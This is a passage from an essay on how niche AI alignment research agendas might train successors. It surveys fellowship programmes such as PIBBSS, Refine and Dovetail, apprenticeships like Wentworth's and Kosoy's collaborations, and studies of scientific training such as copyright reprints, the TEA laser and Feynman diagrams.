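However, he is probably the stream's clearest teaching success, since he could not have constructed the stove example or extended the monotonicity argument without understanding the theory. Matolcsi left with specific reasons that other people could check, whereas someone who leaves because they never got through the definitions has learned little about whether the agenda is promising. Such reasons are valuable to funders and prospective fellows, who otherwise have to rely mostly on the founder's opinion.

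Kosoy also seems to have seen some value in it. She thanked him for the detailed review, and the MATS page for her stream links to it under the description of the agenda. Applicants who read it will know the main objections and will have seen a warning against choosing infra-Bayesianism just because it suits a mathematician, so those who still apply may be more likely to stay.

A count of successors should therefore record informed critics separately from people who left for unknown reasons. If most of a stream's fellows became critics, the founder would be a good teacher with a weak agenda, or at least one that able people found unconvincing. But the agenda might be sound if most left because they couldn't find a salary or a collaborator. MATS's published figures combine critics, others who left the agenda, and people who stayed, as long as they still work on AI safety.

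## What have PIBBSS, Refine and similar programmes produced?

MATS chooses fellows to suit its mentors, so someone who arrives with their own idea may have nowhere to pursue it. Ryan Kidd of MATS raised this problem when donating $25,000 to PIBBSS, a smaller programme for researchers from other fields. Kidd thought that people who start new lines of research would ideally have 12 to 24 months to develop, far longer than MATS gives them. Programmes for such people are an unlikely place to find successors, but they attract experienced scientists whom the founder of a small agenda would rarely meet.

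### PIBBSS

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Its three-month fellowship pairs researchers, most of them near the end of a PhD or beyond it, with mentors from AI alignment. Fellows come from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and law, and each works on a project that connects their field to alignment. The summer 2026 fellowship in London paid $4,000 a month plus housing support.

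A separate affiliate scheme, which took its first researchers in January 2024, is for people who can already direct their own work. At launch, PIBBSS offered them $5,000 a month for six months, extendable to a year, along with regular calls with an adviser and quarterly research retreats. Affiliates had to attend the retreats and write a quarterly report.

| Summer | Fellows | Mentors | Outcomes the organisers reported | Weaknesses they reported |
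|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | 6 to 10 made interesting progress; the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 | Too little written output |
| 2023 | 18 | 11 | Fellows went on to publish, teach courses or join AI safety organisations (no totals) | Few projects on social systems |
| 2024 | 12 | At least 9 | 6 of 8 mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10 | Too little support after the fellowship and for experiments |

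The organisers made most of these judgements themselves, soon after each cohort finished and without a comparison group. PIBBSS credited itself with making a difference to the 12 fellows counted for 2022 largely because many of them had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Introducing people to AI risk is a reasonable aim for a programme that recruits biologists and philosophers, but it is very different from carrying on a research agenda.

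The feedback from mentors is more useful to a founder with little time. Of the ten mentors who answered the 2022 survey, six thought mentoring a fellow was a better use of their time than the alternative, and two thought it was about equal. In 2023 a handful of fellows had no mentor, because the organisers liked their projects and trusted them to work alone. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić judged in *Retrospective* that this essentially worked. Working without a mentor is only possible for experienced people, and the typical fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience than in 2022.

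PIBBSS says in its funding appeal that it would rather "produce new research leads which are pursuing novel bets" than speed up agendas that already have a leader, so finding successors is not its goal. Its favourite example of a novel bet is Simplex.

### Simplex and computational mechanics

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded Simplex in 2024 to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. Computational mechanics is a theory of what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Jim Crutchfield, a physicist at UC Davis, developed it with colleagues.

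In its 2024 funding appeal, Simplex used a source that repeatedly outputs A, then B, then A or B by a fair coin flip. An observer who sees only the letters has to work out which step the source has reached, starting with a probability of 1/3 for each. Suppose the first letter is A. It came either from the step that always gives A, which has probability 1/3, or from the coin flip, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first explanation is twice as likely, and under it the next letter is B, so the observer should expect B with probability 2/3. If the second letter is also A, the first one came from the coin flip, and the next letter must be B.

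Beliefs about three steps can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one step. This observer starts at the centre, moves to an edge after the first A and reaches a corner after the second. With other sources, the possible beliefs form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from sources like these. Using only a linear map, they found the predicted shapes, including the fractals, in the networks' internal activations. Researchers who know in advance what shape a network should contain can check whether their interpretability tools find it.

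The founders learned this theory outside alignment programmes. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers said he first came across it around 2005, as an undergraduate taught by Crutchfield, and later did a PhD in Crutchfield's group. Shai had found one of the papers about eight years before the interview and talked about it so much that he annoyed his neuroscience colleagues, but he never managed to use it.

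Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose emails had drawn Murfet into alignment, brought Shai and Riechers together. He met Shai at a rationality event and later wrote to Riechers out of the blue to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Shai and Riechers both objected that the theory describes systems that change over time, while a transformer passes information in one direction. Riechers changed his mind after seeing that a transformer's internal state does change as it reads a text. The three of them and Sarah Marzen, another researcher who knew the theory, then started looking for ways to apply it. Shai and Riechers worked on this alongside their academic jobs before either joined a programme.

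Riechers became a MATS scholar at the beginning of 2024, and Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate at about the same time. MATS and PIBBSS both list Simplex among their alumni's successes, so it is counted twice, though both programmes did help. Riechers said that machine learning had not been his strength and that MATS surrounded him with people who understood it. PIBBSS supplied a coauthor, Lucas Teixeira, and reports that it greatly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments. Riechers also turned down a tenure-track job in Spain that he had been about to take, which must have been easier with a community and funding on offer.

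The programmes helped two scientists turn a theory they already had into an organisation. Gietelink Oldenziel's contribution may have been the hardest to replace. He helped start two research agendas by persuading academics that their mathematics was relevant to alignment, which cost very little compared with a fellowship. He has since become an adviser to PIBBSS. Nobody has published how many other academics he approached without success, so we can't tell how often this works.

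Simplex also found it easy to involve newcomers. Eight small teams worked on its research questions at a hackathon it ran with PIBBSS and the organisation Apart. One team found the same belief shapes in recurrent networks, an older design. Another found that networks too small to hold the full shape kept a coarser version of it.

### Refine

Refine tried more directly to produce founders of new agendas. Adam Shimi, who had written *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, ran it from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Shimi argued in the LessWrong announcement that AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS mostly offered apprenticeships, and that no programme was dedicated to helping people build original agendas. Refine aimed to produce more researchers like Wentworth, Kosoy, Christiano and Hubinger, each with a radically different approach.

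Shimi looked for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual in alignment, and accepted five. They spent two weeks studying the philosophy of science and how alignment researchers justify their claims, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback on them and writing them up.

Shimi's post-mortem for Conjecture, *What I Learned Running Refine*, reports zero successes among the five participants. A few weeks after the programme ended, two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. There seems to be no later follow-up of the five.

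Shimi blamed the programme's advertising, selection and teaching. It had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were rather uniform and there was no chance of getting, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Selection should have required four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment work at once, coping with the strain of working alone, generating ideas, and changing course after mistakes. Most participants were strong overall, but each needed to improve on at least one of these. The teaching relied too much on Shimi's own concepts and on feedback on participants' ideas. Shimi would instead have begun with a broad tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in models of the alignment problem. Participants did come to understand the problem deeply, but they could have done so much sooner, which would have made the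 feedback on their ideas more useful.

This is unusually frank for a programme's organiser, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Five people are too few to show much, since even if one in five participants succeeded on average, about a third of such groups would have no founder. Kosoy and Wentworth also took years to develop their agendas, so three months and a few weeks is very early to check. All five participants would highly recommend Refine and thought it more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and the group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. But these more flattering results don't prove much either, since some of the participants had already been working in alignment.

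Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi had a research plan for tackling that question now, and Refine therefore had no second cohort. Like a niche agenda, Refine depended on one person, although Shimi passed some of its lessons on to MATS.

AFFINE, a newer retreat where participants mostly tutor each other, also encourages them to look for new ways to frame the alignment problem. Its retrospective came out a month after the first retreat, too soon to know whether any participant has founded an agenda.

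### Dovetail and AI Safety Camp

Dovetail is a small group working on agent foundations. Its founder, Alex Altair, first tried leading other people's research at AI Safety Camp, where his team spent most of the three months catching up on the basics and had little time left for research. This was one of the camp's many projects, and Altair notes that others have led to papers. Most of those involved experiments, which a team can design, run and write up within three months.

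He then received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to run his own fellowship. According to the retrospective he wrote for Dovetail in 2025, 14 people applied and he accepted three, who joined one member of his camp team. He rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew too much for him to help them. The second reason is worrying for succession, because junior mentors may turn away the people best able to take over an agenda.

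By mid-February Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is about 960 hours in total, or an average of six full-time weeks each. They wrote four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Again, getting up to speed took about three months, so he extended the fellowship.

The four fellows each chose a different project. The group met every week, but mostly to check in, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of everyone's work. He thought some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project, where they could have helped each other more. He also wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research. A founder with a developed theory would have more to teach, although Kosoy's stream at MATS had only an hour a week with her.

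Dovetail has since grown. A grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency, paid for a new round of ten-week fellowships from autumn 2025, which could be extended to a year. Altair and Alfred Harwood planned to lead four to six people, so each would supervise only two or three. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, joined in November 2025 and worked on a theorem about when a capable agent must contain a model of its world. In a talk listed by Dovetail, he extended it to agents that sometimes act at random and can see only part of their surroundings. This is a more substantial result than the first cohort's, and the longer fellowship may be one reason. In April 2026, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice that Dovetail was recruiting again. Applicants needed strong mathematical research ability but no experience of AI safety.

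### Founders or successors?

Open-ended programmes seem good at finding people who are nearly founders and giving them time, contacts and technical help. Simplex's founders arrived with a theory. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and another of PIBBSS's successes, already knew the law and needed a reason to apply it to AI. He used the 2023 fellowship to work out how courts could hold AI developers strictly liable for harm, with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. There is much less evidence that these programmes can turn someone without an agenda into a founder. Refine asked people to come up with an agenda in three months, and none of them did. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that open-ended programmes create founders of new agendas more readily than successors to old ones.

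Not all their fellows start something new, either. At least four of the 30 PIBBSS fellows in 2023 and 2024 worked on singular learning theory, factored sets or natural abstractions. Guillaume Corlouer used models with one or two parameters to test whether networks trained by gradient descent behave as singular learning theory predicts. The models did in some cases, but in others training seemed to get stuck in a singular region. His next project with PIBBSS was about lying in language models, so he appears to have stopped working on singular learning theory.

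Magdalena Wache worked more closely with a founder, Garrabrant. Her fellowship project was the theory of factored space models, which she published with him and others. PIBBSS praised both her mathematics and her ability to make difficult ideas accessible. Because Garrabrant is a coauthor, the paper establishes her as a contributor but not yet as an independent researcher.

Yevgeny Liokumovich is the best counterexample. He was an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto when he joined the 2024 fellowship. He worked on deriving some of the smaller terms that researchers usually leave out when they use singular learning theory to compare regions of a model's parameters. He also planned to supervise students in the subject. If he does, he will be training people in singular learning theory without Murfet, as a successor must. Because he has a university post, neither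 he nor his students need to depend on alignment funders. His fellowship ended in September 2024, so new results published since September 2026 would count towards the two-year test for independence.

Dovetail's first cohort also studied Wentworth's ideas without him as their mentor. They read his posts on natural latents together, and one fellow, Dalcy Ku, gave a talk on selection theorems. Altair wants Dovetail to be defined by its agenda rather than by particular people, which might suit an older agenda that has lost its founder. So far, Dovetail has published no result that would make one of its fellows a successor to Wentworth.

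Each new founder also creates another agenda that will need successors. In 2024 Simplex was just Shai and Riechers, who were trying to raise money for four more researchers. By July 2025 they had mentored fellows at both MATS and PIBBSS and were expanding with support from the Astera Institute, a research funder. Other people have since been first authors of at least two papers on the agenda, both coauthored by Shai and Riechers. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski and colleagues, explains how a transformer's design leads it to form fractals slightly different from the ideal ones. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, by Ray and colleagues, studies training data that comes from a mixture of sources.

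*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) is a better sign of independence. Matthew Levinson is the sole author, and he looks for belief geometries in language models trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance what process generated the text. Simplex paid for a scholarship and computing, and Levinson thanks both Simplex founders for their support, so they may have helped choose the problem. A second solo paper in 2028 would be much stronger evidence of independence.

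## Do apprenticeship and coauthorship work better?

Many contributors to niche agendas, including Wache and several of Murfet's colleagues, published their results with the founder. Working closely with a founder may be the best way to learn an agenda, but founders also tend to choose coauthors who are already capable.

### What a text leaves out

A mentor can speed up learning that a student could do alone, for instance by pointing out a mistake and explaining the general pattern behind it. But Wentworth (2021) argued in *The Apprentice Experiment* that skills based on tacit knowledge pass only from person to person. The student watches the mentor work, tries the same thing and gets feedback, ideally every day.

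Choosing problems is probably one of these skills. In 2022 Kosoy described her method to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. She starts with an informal question about AI and makes the strongest simplifying assumptions that don't make it trivial. If she can prove something that takes real work, she starts removing the assumptions. If the mathematics leads to conclusions that make no sense for the original question, she changes the model. A newcomer can understand this description and still not know which assumptions make a question trivial or when to abandon a model.

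Kosoy's research with Appel on infra-Bayesian physicalism provides an example. An agent in that theory has beliefs about the output of every computer program, but some programs run forever and never produce one. Kosoy and Appel thought about how to handle this until Kosoy realised that the theory could assign an output to every program, because the agent would never see evidence about the ones that don't finish. A reader sees only this assumption, but a collaborator can also learn how Kosoy recognised that the problem didn't need solving, and may use the same judgement on the next one.

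Collaborators also see which proofs fail. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended a general method for learning by trial and error to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The original method keeps a best guess about the environment and chooses actions that would do fairly well under any hypothesis that would be hard to tell apart from that guess. Doing well under the other hypotheses matters less, because the actions would soon reveal whether they were true.

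An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows a range of probabilities, so this comparison becomes one-sided. Suppose the best guess is that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and a hypothesis allows any probability of heads between 30% and 70%. The guess fits the hypothesis, even though it is 20 percentage points away from 70%, which the hypothesis also allows. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure only how far the guess is from the nearest probability that the hypothesis allows. That distance is zero here, because the hypothesis allows 50%.

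That change was not enough, because they could not prove any guarantee for hypotheses beyond a fixed cutoff. They solved this by making the cutoff gradual. A hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the limit, for example, can now count at half weight instead of being ignored. For learning problems with T repeated episodes, the total shortfall then grows roughly as √T, whereas the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000, leaving aside the terms for the size of the problem. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The paper explains the obstacle in a few lines, but a coauthor would also know what else they tried and how they realised that it wouldn't work.

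### Is Appel a successor or a cofounder?

Appel began as a distiller of Kosoy's posts. In the original infra-Bayesian sequence, Appel and Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa) credit Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. Appel typed everything up and filled out the proof sketches. The two also call the sequence "a true joint effort" that would not exist without both of them. While working out the details, they found the flaw in Kosoy's earlier idea, so the collaboration improved Kosoy's own research almost from the start.

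Five years later, Appel was first author of the paper on regret bounds. Alphabetical order, which is common in mathematics, would have put Appel first anyway, but Kosoy specifically mentioned the first authorship when she announced the paper.

The paper is not evidence of independence under the two-year test, because Kosoy is a coauthor. Infra-Bayesian results that belong to Appel alone are also hard to identify, since the two have worked together since the theory began. However, *Countably Factored Spaces*, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* index lists under Appel's forum name, extends Garrabrant's theory from finitely many factors to infinitely many, and notions such as history and time still make sense there. Garrabrant had suggested the infinite case as a research direction, so Appel didn't have to find the problem, but solving it without Kosoy is a sign of independence.

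Appel seems better described as a cofounder of infra-Bayesianism than as a successor, because the theory did not exist when Appel joined. Kosoy's wider learning-theoretic agenda is older, and Appel could be a successor there. If Kosoy left, Appel would be the obvious person to take over, with five years' experience of the mathematics and some practice mentoring Parker and Garrod. Appel's affiliation on the 2025 paper is CORAL, Kosoy's group, so somebody would also have to keep CORAL going or find Appel another position.

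### Wentworth's apprentice

Wentworth wanted to find out whether he could create skilled researchers instead of searching for them. He argued that searching gets exponentially harder as more skills are required. For example, if five skills are unrelated and one person in five has each, only one in 3,125 has all five. Teaching five skills should take at most about five times as long as teaching one, if learning one doesn't make the others harder to learn.

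Wentworth planned to advertise for an apprentice, turn away only people who lacked basic technical skills or whom he wouldn't get on with, and choose at random from the rest. Before he could, a LessWrong member called Aysajan posted an open request to become someone's apprentice, and Wentworth accepted him. Wentworth admitted that making such a request takes unusual boldness, which might make the result harder to repeat. Aysajan also had a PhD in operations research and taught at a Canadian business school, so even this light selection produced someone with years of technical training.

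Wentworth expected the apprenticeship to last a few months, but there seems to be no public record of when it ended. Wentworth mostly chose problems outside alignment, which he considered a difficult area to practise in. Aysajan looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions behind a well-known derivation of Bayes' rule. He also did writing exercises and discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies. To find hard problems, he was to read lists of unsolved problems and a university's entire course catalogue, and the two discussed questions such as which magic powers he would like to have.

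Wentworth set no measure of success, because he expected a good result to be obvious. He later wrote that the cycle of practice had never really got going. He thought he had given Aysajan too much freedom to choose problems and should have assigned them at first. He had also started on technical material too early, before Aysajan was in the habit of working with typical examples. The experiment did improve his teaching, since it let him try out with Aysajan about half of the exercises in a later post on his training methods. After mentoring at MATS as well, he concluded that about three people working full-time in one room on the same problems were far more focused than people in other arrangements, given the same amount of his attention.

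Aysajan has no known later work on natural abstraction or selection theorems. This is only weak evidence against apprenticeship as a way to create successors, because Wentworth was not teaching his agenda.

A forum writer called lsusr also offered apprenticeships in 2021, and reported the following year that the experiment had been a disaster for lsusr and most of the apprentices. Lsusr had offered to teach writing, programming or "agency", meaning willpower and initiative, and warned that arriving a minute late to a meeting would end the arrangement. A commenter objected that this selected people who already had initiative, which Wentworth had wanted to avoid. Lsusr replied that the best approach seemed to be to select people and then train them. A comment on Wentworth's own post gives this some support. The commenter had made one full attempt at an apprenticeship, in a different field and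 with a stronger filter than Wentworth's, and it had produced a world-class practitioner.

Lsusr had more success after giving up on teaching. Lsusr gave two willing helpers the most complicated useful tasks they could manage, and within a month one of them had moved from checking the spelling of posts to negotiating a business deal. None of this was alignment research, but Appel also started with work that was immediately useful to Kosoy, writing up proofs, so she didn't have to teach for months before getting anything back. Traditional apprentices worked in return for their training, as another participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out, whereas someone who learns online can leave as soon as they are competent.

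### Wentworth and Lorell

Wentworth's later collaboration with David Lorell has produced more for his agenda. Besides proving their theorem about translating concepts, Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect real minds to use natural latents. A natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas, is the smallest variable that accounts for how the parts of a system are related, so it suits a mind that can pass only limited information between stages of its reasoning. It is also the largest variable an observer can work out from several different parts, so it suits a mind that must cope with missing inputs.

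The paper makes Lorell a contributor, but Lorell has no known results on natural latents without Wentworth, so it is unclear how far Lorell could continue alone.

### Finite factored sets, from explainer to paper

Magdalena Wache came to Garrabrant's theory by explaining it. She wrote *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) in a distillation workshop that Wentworth led at SERI MATS, with feedback from Garrabrant. The post was popular: it has 174 points in GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, an index of posts on the subject, compared with 148 for Garrabrant's own introduction.

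The explainer's main example has two bits, X and Y, which are 00 with probability 1%, 01 with 9%, 10 with 81% and 11 with 9%. The bits are related, but a standard analysis of X and Y alone can't show which caused which. Wache adds a third variable, Z, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. X and Z are each 0 in 10% of cases and both 0 in 1% of cases, so they are independent. In Garrabrant's theory, this means that X and Z are separate factors that jointly determine Y, so X came before Y.

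Readers tested this argument in the comments. One wrote a program that chose Y first and still produced the same percentages. Wache replied that this works only with exactly the right probabilities, and that a slight change to them would make X and Z dependent. Another reader doubted that such coincidences are unlikely when someone has deliberately constructed Z from the other two variables, and cited a theorem whose conditions, Wache agreed, the example doesn't meet. These strangers gave her some of the quick correction that an apprentice gets from a mentor. The argument was about how the theory relates to causal graphs, which later became one of her main contributions to the joint paper.

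Matthias Mayer, another of Garrabrant's coauthors, also began by rewriting the theory. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (Mayer, 2023) presents his bachelor's thesis, which starts with the factors and builds the set of possible outcomes from them, whereas Garrabrant started with the outcomes. In the thesis, Mayer also proved that a computer can always decide whether a list of which variables are independent of each other implies that one variable came before another. Garrabrant had left this question open.

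This is a new result in the agenda without the founder as a coauthor, although Garrabrant posed the question. Since the thesis was student work, passing the two-year test would require another such result from 2025 or later, and none is known.

Both had therefore explained or reformulated the theory before they published with Garrabrant. The resulting paper starts from a weakness of causal graphs. For example, a thermometer reading of a gas might depend on the average energy of the gas particles plus some random error. Once the average is known, the individual energies give no further information about the reading, and once all the individual energies are known, neither does the average, because it can be calculated from them. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the reading is unrelated to the energies and their average, which is false. Factored space models can represent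 the situation correctly.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain who did what at the end of the paper. Garrabrant conceived the framework and found the first proof of its main theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which a model's structure guarantees that two variables are independent. Mayer recast the ideas in the form the paper uses and found a more elegant proof. Wache wrote most of the paper, developed examples and clarified the relationship with causal graphs. Leon Lang worked on the exposition of the proof, and Holger Dell gave guidance and regular feedback. Sam Eisenstat, who had earlier disproved one of Garrabrant's conjectures, contributed examples and ideas that grew into the theory, so he is closer to a cofounder than an apprentice.

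Much of the newcomers' work on the paper was still explanation, but they did it alongside the founder and it came with new mathematics. This is better evidence for Wentworth's theory that distillers can become researchers than anything in the history of the infra-Bayesian explainers. It is weaker evidence that coauthorship made them capable, because before the paper came out, each had published a text that showed a good understanding of the founder's theory, and Mayer had proved a theorem.

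### Mark Xu

Wentworth gave Mark Xu as an example of a distiller on the way to research. One of Xu's explainers covered Paul Christiano's argument that an AI that prefers simple explanations might conclude that it is inside a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation could then manipulate its predictions. Kosoy also discussed this argument with Filan.

Xu became a researcher at ARC, Christiano's organisation, and by 2022 had written papers with him. That fits Wentworth's prediction, but Xu's results are hard to separate from the rest of ARC's joint research.

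### The record so far

| Person and founder | Route in | Joint work | New results in the agenda without the founder | Still active in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Appel, with Kosoy | Set out to summarise her posts | About five years from 2020 | Hard to separate from joint work | Yes, in 2025 |
| Aysajan, with Wentworth | Asked publicly for an apprenticeship | Planned as a few months in 2021 | None known | No known work in it |
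| David Lorell, with Wentworth | Unknown | Length unknown; joint paper in 2025 | None known | Yes, in 2025 |
| Magdalena Wache, with Garrabrant | Wrote an explainer, then joined PIBBSS | At most about two years, to 2024 | None known | Unknown since 2024 |
| Matthias Mayer, with Garrabrant | Reformulated the theory in a thesis | Length unknown; joint paper in 2024 | A proof that inference is decidable, 2023 | Unknown since 2024 |
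| Mark Xu, with Christiano | Wrote explainers | Length unknown; joint papers by 2022 | Hard to separate from joint work | Unknown |

Five of these six people became contributors, and none of the outsiders who wrote the early infra-Bayesian explainers is known to have done so, but the comparison is unfair. Those five are easy to find because they published with a founder, which almost guarantees that they count as contributors. A collaboration that breaks down before publication usually leaves no public record. Wentworth announced his apprenticeship near the start, so it would have been visible whatever the result, and it didn't produce a contributor. Lsusr's offer was also public from the start, and that attempt mostly failed.

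### The founder's time

Wentworth recommended daily contact. An hour of conversation every working day for six months adds up to about 130 hours, compared with about twelve for all the group calls in Kosoy's MATS stream. A founder who teaches through daily contact can train only a few people, and loses much of the time spent teaching whenever one of them changes subject. Joint papers reduce this burden, because the founder's own research advances during the same hours.

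Some people need much less help. Kosoy told Petillo that she tends to learn things on her own, and Mayer's best-known result answered a question that Garrabrant had published for anyone to try. A founder could therefore start with methods that take little time, such as publishing a list of open problems, and save the daily conversations for people who have already made progress on one of the problems.

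Close collaboration also makes independence harder to judge. Wentworth warned that a student can come to rely on the mentor for direction, and a long run of joint papers can hide this, since outsiders don't know who chose the problems. But someone who works happily with a founder for ten years may be the best person to take over and still never pass the two-year test. The founder could test whether such a collaborator can work independently by giving them a promising area, letting them choose the problem, and staying out of the work until they publish.

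## What do studies of training in other sciences show?

Nobody has assigned newcomers to alignment founders at random, and the known apprenticeships are few enough to fit in one table. Researchers have studied the same mechanisms in larger sciences, sometimes in samples of thousands of people. In a few cases, a war, a purge or a death changed who had access to a text or a teacher, for reasons largely unrelated to talent. None of these studies covers a field as small as a niche alignment agenda, so it matters why each effect occurred and whether the same reason would apply to a group of three or four people.

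### Cheaper books

Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used a wartime change in the law to measure what happens when technical texts become easier to get. In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books word for word. Biasi and Moser explain in a brief for the Cato Institute that the licences broke the monopoly because each lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again. They compared citations to the reprinted chemistry and mathematics books with citations to Swiss books in the same fields. They also compared authors writing in English with authors writing in other languages, who had less to gain from American reprints.

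The reprinted books each gained about 0.2 English-language citations a year, a 67% rise, according to the American Economic Association. That implies a starting rate of roughly 0.3 a year, so these were specialist books with few readers. The number of new PhDs also rose more near libraries that held the books. The 2018 version of the study covered 334 reprinted books and 1,683 Swiss ones, according to Copyright Evidence, a wiki about copyright research.

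The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Biasi and Moser's 2018 working paper linked each 10% fall in price to 43% more citations. Another early version put the fall in price at 25%, and together the two figures would imply that citations more than doubled. That version also reported particularly strong benefits in mathematics, which is encouraging for theoretical agendas because mathematicians can work from books without a laboratory.

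But the infra-Bayesian explainers have always been free, so price can't have held their readers back. The wartime readers were presumably working scientists who could already use such books and only lacked a copy. The study is good evidence that text helps people who have the background, but it offers little evidence about people who have the text and can't follow it.

### A proof that few people understood

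A closer parallel to distillation comes from topology. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the continuous version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that a four-dimensional space with certain general features of a sphere can be matched to a sphere point by point without tearing. Freedman had worked on it alone for years, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021). Forty years later, the few mathematicians who still understood the proof were growing old and leaving the field, according to Quanta's *The Year in Math and Computer Science* (2021).

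The theorem was always well known. Most of what topologists know about four-dimensional spaces of this kind depends on it, so they kept using it even as fewer and fewer of them could follow the proof. An alignment agenda could likewise lose its experts while still being widely cited.

*The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021) is a 496-page attempt to prevent that. Its publisher calls it the first thorough and approachable account of the proof. It adds many missing details and explains from the beginning decomposition space theory, a branch of topology that had gone out of fashion. Its length suggests how much a short proof can leave to the reader's training.

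A mathematician writing on the blog SPP 2026 welcomed the book but was bothered by a remark from one of the experts, Peter Teichner, that a proof becomes true when it convinces the experts. Taken literally, this means that everyone else's understanding doesn't matter and that a result is at risk when the experts retire. A readable book reduces that risk by letting new people become experts.

The case shows that a text can preserve an argument after decades of neglect, provided that someone writes it while people who understand the argument are still available. It doesn't show that a text produces researchers, because nobody seems to have counted how many topologists have since learned the proof from the book or extended it. Freedman's theorem also had a large profession interested in saving its proof, and infra-Bayesianism has no such profession.

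### What the papers left out

The classic evidence that written accounts can leave out essential know-how comes from a study of attempts to copy a laser. Around 1970, physicists in Canada announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the people involved and reported in 1974 that no laboratory in his study had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

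One difficulty was that some of the wires had to be short for the laser to work, but a circuit diagram shows only what a wire connects. Some people had built a working laser without realising that the length mattered, so they couldn't have put it in a paper.

Collins studied only a few laboratories, and a laser is a physical object with many details that nobody thinks to record. A written proof can in principle contain everything a reader needs to check it, so the tacit part of a mathematical agenda is more likely to be judgement, such as Kosoy's judgement about which assumptions to simplify.

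The historian David Kaiser found a similar pattern in a technique that needs only pen and paper. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in 1948 to organise long calculations about interacting particles, but they baffled many of the physicists who first saw them. In his 2005 book on how the diagrams spread, Kaiser gives much of the credit to Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method from Feynman in person. Dyson wrote up the rules and coached a group of postdocs at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The postdocs then took jobs at other universities and taught the method to their colleagues and students, several years before textbooks on it appeared.

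Dyson's role resembles that of the distillers Wentworth proposes, who work with a researcher, except that Dyson also taught people face to face and was already an outstanding physicist. His example also suggests an arrangement that takes less of the founder's time than daily meetings. Feynman did not have to train every user himself, because Dyson could train a group who would soon disperse.

However, the diagrams changed as they spread through personal teaching. Physicists in different places drew them differently and used them for different problems, and some later kept the diagrams while rejecting the theory Dyson had used to justify them. The diagrams helped with calculations many physicists already wanted to do, and universities were hiring. A niche agenda usually has neither advantage, so Kaiser's history is a poor guide to how fast one could spread.

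### Short courses

*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 students who began life-science PhDs at 53 American institutions in 2014. Forty-eight attended a boot camp or a summer "bridge" programme shortly before or after their first year. Such programmes last from two days to about eight weeks. The students submitted research proposals or reports before starting the PhD, then after one year and after two. Two experts scored each submission without knowing who had written it. Feldon and colleagues also checked the students' publications and surveyed the students about their confidence, supervisors and sense of belonging.

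None of the 115 comparisons showed a significant difference between students who had attended the boot camps and students who had not. When the analysis controlled only for gender, two comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold before correction for the number of tests, and both favoured the students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six such results on average. Even on the skills the boot camps taught most often, such as data analysis and experimental design, the differences were no larger than chance would often produce.

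Their main explanation is that people learn more when the same teaching is spread out. They cite an experiment in which students who took a statistics course over six months did better on tests than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Another possible explanation is that research skills develop in a certain order. Students seem to make little progress in designing experiments until they can use the literature to frame a question, so a course on design may come too early. People training successors for a theoretical agenda could run into the same problem if they teach proof techniques to students who don't yet understand what the theorems are for.

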